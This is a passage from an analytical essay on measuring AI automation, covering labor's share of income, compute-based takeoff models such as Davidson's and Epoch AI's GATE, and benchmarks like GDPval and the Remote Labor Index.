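They assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year and that the economy grows by 3%. The result is then just under 1 with an automation rate of 1.7%, and about 2 with the computer industry's rate of about 4%. The threshold for an explosion is an automation rate of 1.75%. The 1.7% they measured is much too close to that threshold to rule out an explosion, given how rough the measurement is. But even a result of 2 leads to an explosion only after about 40 years, because the weak links take that long to disappear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026)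 describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

The disagreement is partly about how soon robots will be able to do physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any such task that growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. It says that weak links will remain, but that they will be things like energy. Its evidence is mainly the rapid progress of AI on cognitive tests, so its prediction about physical work depends on a guess about how well that progress will carry over.

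Reaching 100% automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth either. Korinek and Suh show that a fixed supply of something essential, such as minerals, can stop growth even when machines do all the work. People may also decide to keep some jobs human, such as those of priests and judges. But if AI also automates research, growth can explode before machines do everything.

### What ten more points are worth

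The formulas for unlimited tasks, again with an elasticity of 0.3, show how much the same ten-point rise in the automated share adds to output at different starting levels.

| Rise in the share | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | Output rises by 5% | Output rises by 18% |
| From 80% to 90% | Output rises by 35% | Output rises 2.7-fold |
| From 90% to 100% | Labor no longer limits output | Labor no longer limits output |

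The share of tasks that people still do is a more useful measure than the share automated. If displaced workers move to other tasks, output rises 2.7-fold each time the share done by people halves, so going from 90% automated to 95% raises output by the same factor as going from 20% to 60%. A forecaster who expects 20% of tasks to be automated when the true figure will be 25% underestimates output by about 9%. One who expects 90% when the true figure will be 95% predicts a 27-fold increase in output instead of a 72-fold one.

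## Labor's share of income as a milestone

A milestone for the share of the wage bill that AI can automate differs from one for labor's share of income. "AI can do work for which people now earn 10% of all wages" is a claim about what AI can do, with work valued at today's pay, and it could be true before any firm buys the AI. "Labor's share of national income has fallen by 10%" is a claim about who received the money after firms, workers and prices had adjusted.

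Suppose workers earn $50 of an economy's $100 total income. AI then becomes able to do a tenth of their work, measured by pay, for $0.50 instead of $5.

| What happens | Workers' income | Total income | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms don't use the AI | $50 | $100 | 50% |
| Firms use it and keep the savings as profit, and displaced workers stay idle | $45 | $100 | 45% |
| Firms use it and cut their prices, and displaced workers stay idle | $45 | $95.50 | 47.1% |
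| Firms use it and cut their prices, and displaced workers find new jobs at their old pay | $50 | $100.50 | 49.8% |

In every row, AI can do 10% of the original work, weighted by pay. Labor's share falls by 10% only in the second row, from 50% to 45%, and that fall could also be described as five percentage points.

A milestone based on labor's share of income is attractive because statistics offices publish the figure. Nobody has to list tasks, rate them or guess how long they take, so two forecasters can settle a bet by looking up the figure. The milestone also measures the economy after it has adjusted, as ParrotRobot wanted, but it doesn't track the share of tasks that machines do.

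### Two opposing forces

Automation moves income from workers to capital. When software replaces a payroll clerk, some of the money that paid the clerk goes to the software's owners. But if tasks are complements (an elasticity of substitution below 1), cheaper machines reduce capital's share, because firms spend less on the tasks that machines do.

If every machine task costs the same, and so does every human task, the production function from the previous section implies:

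capital's share / labor's share = (tasks machines do / tasks people do) × (cost of a machine task / cost of a human task)^(1−e)

Suppose the elasticity e is 0.3, and machines do half the tasks at the same cost as people. Capital and labor then each get half the income. If the cost of a machine task falls to a tenth that of a human one, capital's share drops to 17%. Machines would have to do 83% of the tasks to bring capital's share back to half.

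Both forces have probably affected computers. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and later fell to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing fell faster than firms found new uses for it. If someone in 2000 had defined a computerized economy as one where computers earn 10% of income, the economy would have moved further from that milestone as computers spread. AI's share of income could also fall as AI spreads.

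The two forces can also balance. Jones and Tonetti credit this result to a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones (a different Jones) and Xiaojie Liu. In that paper, automation raises capital's share, better machines lower it, and the economy grows steadily even though automation is far from complete. But the balance isn't guaranteed. Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) found that only one form of automation technology in their model was consistent with both continuing automation and the steady income shares that economists traditionally assume.

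A rough balance seems to have held in the US for half a century. The table compares Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the share of tasks automated with the income shares they used for the same years.

| Year | Tasks machines did | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 65% |
| 1975 | 55% | 67% |
| 2000 | 72% | 67% |
| 2023 | 81% | 58% |

Between 1950 and 2000, machines took over more than half of the tasks people had been doing, and labor's share of income rose slightly. It then fell by nine percentage points, although automation had, if anything, slowed a little. The task figures are ChatGPT's estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong for labor's share to have tracked automation.

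Economists disagree about how much labor's share changes when machines improve at tasks they already do. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that these improvements have only "ambiguous and minor effects", while automation always reduces labor's share and new tasks raise it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the improvements are large enough to offset the effect of decades of automation. Labor's share is a reasonable guide to automation minus new tasks if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, but it could stay level through almost any amount of automation if Jones and Tonetti are.

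### When nearly everything is automated

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the three possible paths for the last few tasks lead to very different income shares:

- If machines eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100% and labor's falls to zero.
- If people must always do some tasks, say 5%, labor's share eventually rises to 100%. The other 95% become so cheap that almost all spending goes on the tasks people still do.
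- If the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the income shares can settle down. In the simulation based on US private business, capital's share stays at about 37%, close to its average since 1950.

Labor can therefore earn almost all income even when automation is nearly complete. The formula shows how this happens as machines get cheaper, again with an elasticity of 0.3.

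| Cost of a machine task compared with a human one | Labor's share, 50% of tasks automated | Labor's share, 80% automated | Labor's share, 95% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| A tenth | 83% | 56% | 21% |
| A hundredth | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| A thousandth | 99% | 97% | 87% |

A labor share of about 57%, roughly the 2023 figure in Jones and Tonetti's data, could mean that machines do 80% of tasks at a tenth of the human cost or 95% at a hundredth. Labor's share alone can't distinguish these two economies, though people in the second would have far fewer kinds of work to choose from.

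A low labor share doesn't show that workers are poor. *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, by Ray and Mookherjee, describes an economy where people can keep accumulating machines but can't copy themselves. Labor's share falls towards zero, yet real wages could rise forever. If total income grew a hundredfold while labor's share fell from 50% to 5%, workers would earn ten times as much as before.

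### Labor's share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that this puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

The most widely quoted series on labor's share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy. Labor's share in this series peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, but only 55.5% from 2020 to early 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, as reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls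 to record low* (2026).

Labor's share of income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest level reported, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The labor share index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series then fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of roughly 52.4%. That was 1.6% lower than a year earlier.

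In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York dispute that owners of capital now get the other half of income. Of each dollar of gross income in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. About 10 cents went to corporate income tax and to taxes such as sales taxes and tariffs. Workers' pay and benefits made up 68.3% of the net income left after subtracting both.

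| Measure | Labor's share, second quarter of 2026 | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income | 50.4% | At least half in every year from 1929 to 2025 |
| BLS series for nonfarm business | 52.8% | 62.4% on average in the 1980s |
| Pay and benefits, share of net income | 68.3% | About 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s |

DiSalvo and York are right that the gross figures exaggerate what investors receive. But their own measure has fallen by almost seven points since the 1970s, and the part of net income that clearly goes to capital rose from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. Some of that income isn't what most people think of as capital income. For instance, national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would pay to live in their own homes. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out that rental income grew by 92% between early 2015 and early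 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%.

### Why it fell, and whether AI is involved

Economists had several explanations for the decline in labor's share of income before ChatGPT was released. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalization. Others point to rising markups, the gap between firms' prices and their costs.

*How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that automation reduced labor's share of income. Between 1980 and 2020, labor's share fell most in manufacturing, retail and wholesale. In industries that adopted more robots, output rose while labor's share and employment fell, and metalworking industries that adopted computer-controlled machine tools followed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that automation lowered labor's share in those industries, but weaker evidence about the whole economy, where the fall was smaller because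 activity shifted between sectors.

Restrepo also estimates that the average US worker lost 15% of their initial tasks to computer-based automation between 1980 and 2016. That estimate can't be used to test whether labor's share tracks the share of tasks automated, because Restrepo calculated it partly from declines in labor's share in industries that automated.

AI can't explain most of the decline, which began two decades before ChatGPT. DiSalvo and York find that the biggest jump in capital's share since 2000 also came before ChatGPT, in 2020 and 2021. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the productivity gains so far predate AI. Daco attributes them to a decade of earlier automation, slower hiring after firms had overstaffed, and capital spending.

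The fall in 2025 and 2026 is harder to interpret, because AI use was growing quickly at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the BLS series had already reached a record low of 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025. But most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI at their firms. Higher tariffs would also lower labor's share of gross income, since tariff revenue counts as income that doesn't go to workers.

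AI may have lowered labor's share without replacing any workers, because building data centers raises chipmakers' profits and adds to depreciation. The evidence so far doesn't show that automation by AI has moved labor's share. An effect of a few tenths of a point would be very hard to spot in a series that, as first published, fell by 0.8 points in a single quarter.

### What a labor-income milestone has to specify

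A forecast that "workers will get less than half of national income" would have come true in the third quarter of 2026 by the broadest gross measure. The BLS series was still above 52%, and labor's share of net income was 68% a quarter earlier. The choice between gross and net income could matter even more as AI spreads. If firms have to replace AI chips every few years, the replacement cost will count as non-labor income in the gross figures, even though it doesn't make the chips' owners richer.

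Self-employment income is also hard to classify, since it is partly pay for work and partly a return on investment. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the average hourly pay of employees in their sector and treats the rest of their income as capital income. If a freelance accountant uses AI to earn $2,000 in a ten-hour week, and employees average $50 an hour, the BLS method counts $500 as labor income and $1,500 as capital income, though the accountant may see it all as pay. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of self-employment income to capital in 1990 and about half in 2026, which accounts for some of the decline in the BLS series. In their own figures, capital's share of net income is 22.6% if all self-employment income counts as labor income and 31.7% if it all counts as capital income.

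Labor's share also depends on who owns the AI. In the $100 economy, suppose the AI's owner charges the full $5 that firms used to pay workers, and the displaced workers stay idle. If the owner is a domestic company with almost no employees, labor's share falls to 45%. If the company is foreign, the $5 is no longer part of domestic income, and labor's share is $45 out of $95, or 47.4%. A country that imports all its AI could therefore report a smaller fall in labor's share than one that makes its own, even if both lost the same number of jobs. If the displaced workers owned shares in the AI company through their pensions, they would get some of the money back, but it would still count as capital income.

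The milestone needs a date and a minimum duration. Displacement can affect labor's share only after firms adopt AI, which may be years after AI could do the work. The share may then fall while AI is still expensive and recover as AI gets cheaper, so a fall lasting only one quarter shouldn't count.

The threshold also has to be well below the current level. If the BLS series keeps falling by 1.6% a year, it will drop below 50% in about three years even if AI has no additional effect. The existing trend would take decades to reach 30%, so crossing that threshold soon would be strong evidence of a major change. But failing to cross it would be weak evidence that AI had automated little, since machines could do 95% of tasks and still leave workers with more than half of all income.

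## Task shares in compute-based takeoff models

Labor's share of income describes an economy that has already adjusted to automation. Some AI forecasters instead start with the computing power that developers use to train AI, and estimate what share of tasks the resulting systems could do. They then use a forecast of computing power to estimate when AI will reach each automation-share milestone.

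Later models of this kind mostly build on the one Davidson published in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how many years would pass between two milestones, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

### From computing power to a share of tasks

Davidson measures training in effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms let developers train an equally good system with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts ten times. Three things determine the effective compute of the largest training run:

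effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

He then guessed that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take about 10³⁶ operations to train AI that could perform 100% of cognitive tasks and about 10³² to train AI that could perform 20%. The first figure builds on earlier work by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

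The share rises with effective compute between the thresholds. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, it adds 20 percentage points, so AI trained with 10³³ operations could do 40% of tasks and AI trained with 10³⁴ could do 60%.

Davidson chose the 10,000-fold gap between the thresholds as a compromise between some loose analogies. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of roughly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only 10-fold to 100-fold, but they require extrapolating far beyond any human brain. If AI has to learn the hardest tasks from examples that each take months to work through, the gap could be well over 100,000-fold. Davidson thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

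He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success, such as driving, without being much use for anything else. By 50%, it might already be transforming the world, so a measurement that began there would miss much of the change.

Davidson assumes, as a rule of thumb, that workers receive half of a $100 trillion world output, so automating 20% of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year and automating 1% is worth about $500 billion. Davidson thinks the $10 trillion is a bit high because many tasks have a physical part, but a simple growth model gives a similar figure. If the displaced workers move to the other 80% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 25% more labor. If AI also increases the work done on the automated tasks by 25%, and labor's share of income is half, output rises by about 12%, or $12 trillion.

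### The feedback from automated research

Davidson first asked how quickly people would cross the gap if AI didn't help them. He expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow about fivefold a year at first, as developers devoted a larger fraction of the world's AI chips to a single run. Once they couldn't increase that fraction further, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. At the average rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years.

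Davidson then let AI take over tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy. If AI does half of the research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the research they get done. If AI labor on its half is unlimited, his best guess about bottlenecks implies an eightfold increase. The extra research raises effective compute, so AI can do more tasks and research speeds up again. AI also raises world output, which pays for larger training runs.

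Two further assumptions affect takeoff speed. Davidson expected AI research to be slightly easier to automate than other work, so AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks might already do 40% of research tasks. He also assumed that investors would "wake up" and spend far more once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks.

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, simple calculation | 8 |
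| Human effort only, full model | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

Among simulations that reached full automation by 2100, the 10th percentile was 0.8 years and the 90th was 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the best-guess estimate partly because Davidson redrew the assumptions whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This cut the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. After allowing for things the model leaves out, he kept the median at 3 years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

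If the requirement for 100% automation stays fixed, a larger gap makes the takeoff slower but full automation earlier, because weaker AI starts helping with research sooner. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't mean that full automation is far away.

### What has happened since

In Davidson's median simulation, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks by 2043. Progress has been faster than he assumed. His simulation had software efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, which he considered conservative. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, assumes that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, which means doubling about every five months. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating Davidson's model with newer data on compute and algorithms moves the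 median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The 20% threshold also looks too high. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 30 times the largest one when Davidson wrote. If software efficiency had grown fivefold every year from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, that run would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms. Davidson thought AI would need 10³² operations, more than 60 times as many, to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Yet Kwa assumes that AI could already do 25% to 50% of AI R&D tasks in January 2026. Kwa's range is an educated guess, and AI R&D may be much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. But Davidson expected it to be only slightly easier, so at least one of Davidson's assumptions was probably wrong.

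### GATE: more tasks or more labor

Epoch AI's GATE model extends Davidson's approach to investment and growth across the world economy. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, arrange all labor tasks in order of complexity and let AI take them over from the simplest up. The share automated, f, depends on the effective compute C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₁) / (log C₂ − log C₁)

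Here f₀ is the share automated at the start, C₁ is the level of effective compute at which the share begins to rise, and C₂ is the level at which AI can do everything. With the default settings, the shares are:

| Effective compute, in operations | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| 3 × 10³² | 40% |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 70% |
| 3 × 10³⁶ or more | 100% |

These thresholds aren't directly comparable with Davidson's, since GATE measures software efficiency relative to the start of 2025 instead of 2020. GATE's starting share of 10% is also much higher than his estimate of less than 1%, mainly because it includes older computing, which he left out. Erdil and colleagues based the 10% figure partly on global spending on computing and partly on Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on automation between 1987 and 2017.

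C also includes the compute used to run a model, because developers can get better results by letting it work longer on each problem. In GATE, running a model with 100 times as much compute is as good as training it with 10 times as much. The default limit on this trade is 100,000 times the running compute, which is equivalent to about 300 times the training compute. The latest model can therefore do a task slightly beyond its usual ability if it is given much more running compute, but no amount lets it do a much harder one.

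Computing power also determines how much AI labor each automated task gets. Erdil and colleagues measure this in "digital workers", meaning the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of the task:

digital workers on a task = computing power used to run AI on it / computing power per digital worker

By default, a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a year for the simplest task and 10²⁴ for the most complex. Erdil and colleagues estimate that about 10²⁸ operations a year were available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would be enough for 10 trillion digital workers on the simplest task but only 10,000 on the most complex. AI could therefore be able to do every task while most people doing the most complex ones kept their jobs, which is why Davidson distinguishes "readily perform" from "readily automate".

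In the accounts office, the automated share rises when AI becomes able to answer suppliers' questions. Running more copies of the AI that checks invoices gets more invoices checked but doesn't change the share. Economists call the first change the extensive margin of automation and the second the intensive margin. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so extra invoice checking soon adds little to the office's output unless the office can also do more of its other tasks.

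What displaced workers do next matters for the same reason. GATE offers two extreme assumptions: they move at once to the remaining tasks, or they never work again. Starting from an economy in which people do everything, the equations give these increases in output when AI labor becomes unlimited on some tasks and the stock of machines and buildings stays the same:

| Share automated | Displaced workers never work again | Displaced workers move |
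|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | About 3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 45 times |

Erdil and colleagues nevertheless say that the choice typically affects the path of growth only modestly. This is presumably because the share in their simulations keeps rising towards 100%, where human labor stops being a bottleneck under either assumption.

### GATE's results and Golub's review

GATE has a single imaginary planner instead of competing companies. The planner decides how much of the world's output people consume and how much they invest in chips, research and other capital. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how much compute each task will need.

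Epoch AI's article *GATE* (2025), published alongside the paper, describes the early results. Investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even on conservative assumptions, the world could accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, economic growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%.

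GATE assumes that enough compute can automate any task, so its results can estimate when full automation would happen but can't show that it is possible. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. One reason is that the model lets software replace people at physical work without robots. An optional version makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before 100%, which should reduce early investment. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that don't represent its own views.

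The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, thought the model would become a benchmark for economists. He particularly liked that it treats hardware and software separately. A better algorithm improves every chip firms already own, but they have to buy new chips to benefit from a better chip design.

Golub's main criticism was that GATE keeps the elasticity of substitution constant. AI that does routine work can make experienced workers more valuable, but more capable AI might later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could fail if this relationship changed over time. He also objected to the idea that firms accumulate digital workers, since they accumulate chips and algorithms and can switch copies of an AI on and off. That objection is mostly about wording, and his point about new tasks matters more for the automated share. For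 example, people might take part in trials of drugs that AI has designed, but GATE's fixed list of tasks can't include new work like that. A share of 100% in GATE means AI can do everything on the list, and we can't use the model to determine whether people would find other things to do.

### From all tasks to coding and research

More recent models concentrate on AI research, because automating it could speed up everything else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, sets milestones for particular kinds of work. In its model, an Automated Coder could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could replace its human researchers too. The Superhuman AI Researcher also needs "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. The model still contains a share of coding tasks, but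 forecasters quote dates for the milestones instead.

The project also now sets the compute requirement by extrapolating from METR's time horizons instead of comparing AI with the brain. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This resembles Cotra's "parity" threshold, and AI could reach it while human engineers were still useful. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, and the project's next update reported slightly shorter timelines again.

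The project also measures takeoff differently from Davidson. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the project estimates 1.5 years at full speed from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is half of Davidson's 3 years, but it doesn't show that the project expects faster progress, because nobody knows what share of all cognitive tasks AI will be able to do when it can replace programmers. The project's endpoint is also more demanding than Davidson's, which requires AI only to match a human professional.

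Kwa's model for METR keeps a task share, but only for AI R&D. He wanted something simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, in which one assumption about time horizons can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In his version:

share = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly the share rises. The curve is steepest in the middle and approaches 100% without reaching it. If researchers do only the tasks AI can't do, and those tasks limit progress, they work 1/(1 − share) times as fast. A share of 50% doubles their speed, and 99% multiplies it by 100. This formula holds only if the share is weighted by hours, since automating a hundred five-minute tasks saves less time than automating one that takes a week.

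Kwa's median date for 99% is 2032, but his range for v implies that getting from 50% to 99% could take from about 1,000 to 240 million times as much effective compute. He says the two main uncertainties in forecasts like his are how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks and how to measure progress in algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also uses a share of AI research tasks. He asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. As in GATE, AI can improve by becoming able to do more tasks (capability) or doing more work with each chip (efficiency). Neither alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, because greater capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, and greater efficiency still leaves progress limited by the tasks that people do.

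Progress can accelerate only if each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling of both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and include values too low for acceleration. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them, so the share of tasks AI can do probably won't determine whether progress keeps accelerating.

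| Model | Tasks in the denominator | How the model sets the share |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 pay | Training compute, with thresholds based on the brain |
| GATE | All labor tasks, weighted equally | Training and running compute |
| AI Futures Project | Coding tasks, with research taste separate | Effective compute, with thresholds based on time horizons |
| METR | AI R&D tasks | Effective compute, starting from a guess at today's share |
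| Tadepalli | AI research tasks | Time horizons and how long tasks take people |

### Ranking tasks by compute

In Davidson's model, GATE, and Korinek and Suh's model, AI trained with more compute can do harder tasks. Davidson illustrates this with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI is a rising tide and tasks are places on a map. The water covers arithmetic and chess first and eventually reaches the hardest tasks, at the peaks.

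AI's abilities in 2026 don't follow an order that people would expect. Claude Opus 4.5 beat every human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam, yet the later Opus 5.5 got at least one key field wrong in 36% of the tax returns in one test. This doesn't refute the assumption, since the order of difficulty may differ between AI and people. The bigger problem is that some tasks may need something other than compute. For example, a robot would need suitable hands and a lot of experience with moving children to be able to dress a child, and more chips would not provide either.

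Forecasts of the total share don't strictly require tasks to be automated in a fixed order. Suppose one developer trains AI on legal documents and another uses the same amount of compute to train robots. Their systems will be able to do different tasks. Davidson's dates could still be right if both could do about 20% of the total, but not if one could do 20% and the other 2%. His model requires compute to predict the size of the share, whichever tasks are in it.

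Erdil and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why it might not. Some new algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, while others make new tasks possible, and effective compute treats the two as the same. Physical work may follow different rules from cognitive work. Delays in moving data between chips may also severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, far below the 3 × 10³⁶ that GATE requires for full automation. Better software and longer running times would then have to make up the remaining factor of at least 300,000. GATE's default limits cap their combined contribution at a factor of about 3 million, which is enough only if the training limit is near the top of the 10²⁸ to 10³¹ range.

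They reply, partly on practical grounds, that a model with several kinds of tasks would be slow to compute and highly speculative, because nobody has good measurements of the economic value of physical tasks or of what it takes for robots to do them. They also point out that GATE can work with any curve that relates compute to the automated share. This makes it easy to test different guesses but doesn't help anyone choose the right one.

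Data could be another limit, but neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes it as a separate input. Public text for training may run out, and data on tasks that require physical experiments may be especially expensive to collect. Davidson replies that accounting for data could make takeoff slower or faster, since takeoff would be faster if developers could increase the supply of data quickly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project guesses that including data would make his forecasts slightly later.

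AI took decades to progress from human beginner to champion level at chess, Go and checkers, which seems to conflict with a three-year takeoff across most of the economy. Davidson suggests that people who are paid to play these games span a much narrower range of skill, and AI crossed that range faster. Investment in game-playing AI also grew more slowly, and AI wasn't speeding up the research.

Deployment delays are less of a problem for the share itself, because Davidson defined it by what firms could adopt within a year. They are a serious problem for his forecasts of economic growth, which assume that AI is used as soon as it is developed. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because those industries face less regulation and don't have to win over wary customers. If he is right, the feedback from automated research could be strong even if most firms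 are slow to adopt AI.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe the share directly. Davidson says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he knows of no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems can collectively do across all cognitive tasks. He thinks the share corresponds to something real, but AI could pass 20% without anyone being able to confirm it. Kwa considered testing his model on the years before 2026 but concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated so little AI research before 2025. He suggests estimating the current share from records of how people use coding agents, from randomized trials, or from what AI companies' staff say about how much faster they work.

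## Inferring the share from tests of AI on real work

Researchers can estimate the share of work AI can do by giving it a sample of real tasks and grading the results. Suppose they drew 1,000 tasks at random from all paid work, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the pay people earn for it. If AI passed 400 of them, the wage-weighted share of work it can do would be about 40%, with a margin of error of three percentage points.

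A test score can be read as the share of work automated only if four conditions hold. The tasks must be a fair sample of the task universe. The analyst must know how much pay or time each task represents. A pass must mean that an employer could stop paying someone to do the task. The AI must receive the task as a worker would, with the same vague instructions and missing files. No existing test meets all four. Two of the best-known tests came out in October 2025, and the top score was 47.6% on one and 2.5% on the other.

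### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI designed its test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), to cover a large part of the US economy. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector they chose up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o judged which O*NET tasks were digital, and an occupation qualified if these made up at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

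Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. A task usually comes with reference files and requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The professionals chose which tasks to submit, so the sample isn't random. Each occupation also has the same number of tasks, so the overall score isn't weighted by how much each occupation earns.

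For the published scores, other professionals compared unlabeled work by AI and by a human expert on 220 of the tasks. They could sometimes guess which was the AI's, since one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of cases. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

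A score of 47.6% shows how AI's work compares with an expert's, not what share of the tasks AI can do. An automation share depends on whether the work is good enough to use. If graders compared two equally good professionals, each would lose almost half the time, even if all their work was usable. AI may likewise lose with a spreadsheet that is good enough to send to a client, or win with one that contains a serious error because the expert's was worse.

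*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a more suitable pass mark, which is that a reasonable client would accept the work. Its 240 projects come mostly from past work bought from freelancers. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another supplies a voiceover and wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200. Trained evaluators compare AI's work with the freelancer's to decide whether it passes.

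The freelance platform Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of these, for example because the work was physical, took a long time to show results or was hard to judge in a web browser. They also excluded projects that required dealing with people. The final projects cover 23 categories.

Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but AI failed almost every project, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95%.

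Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and, by mid-2026, 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The rise came from changes in the test setup as well as from better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each AI a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second AI agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

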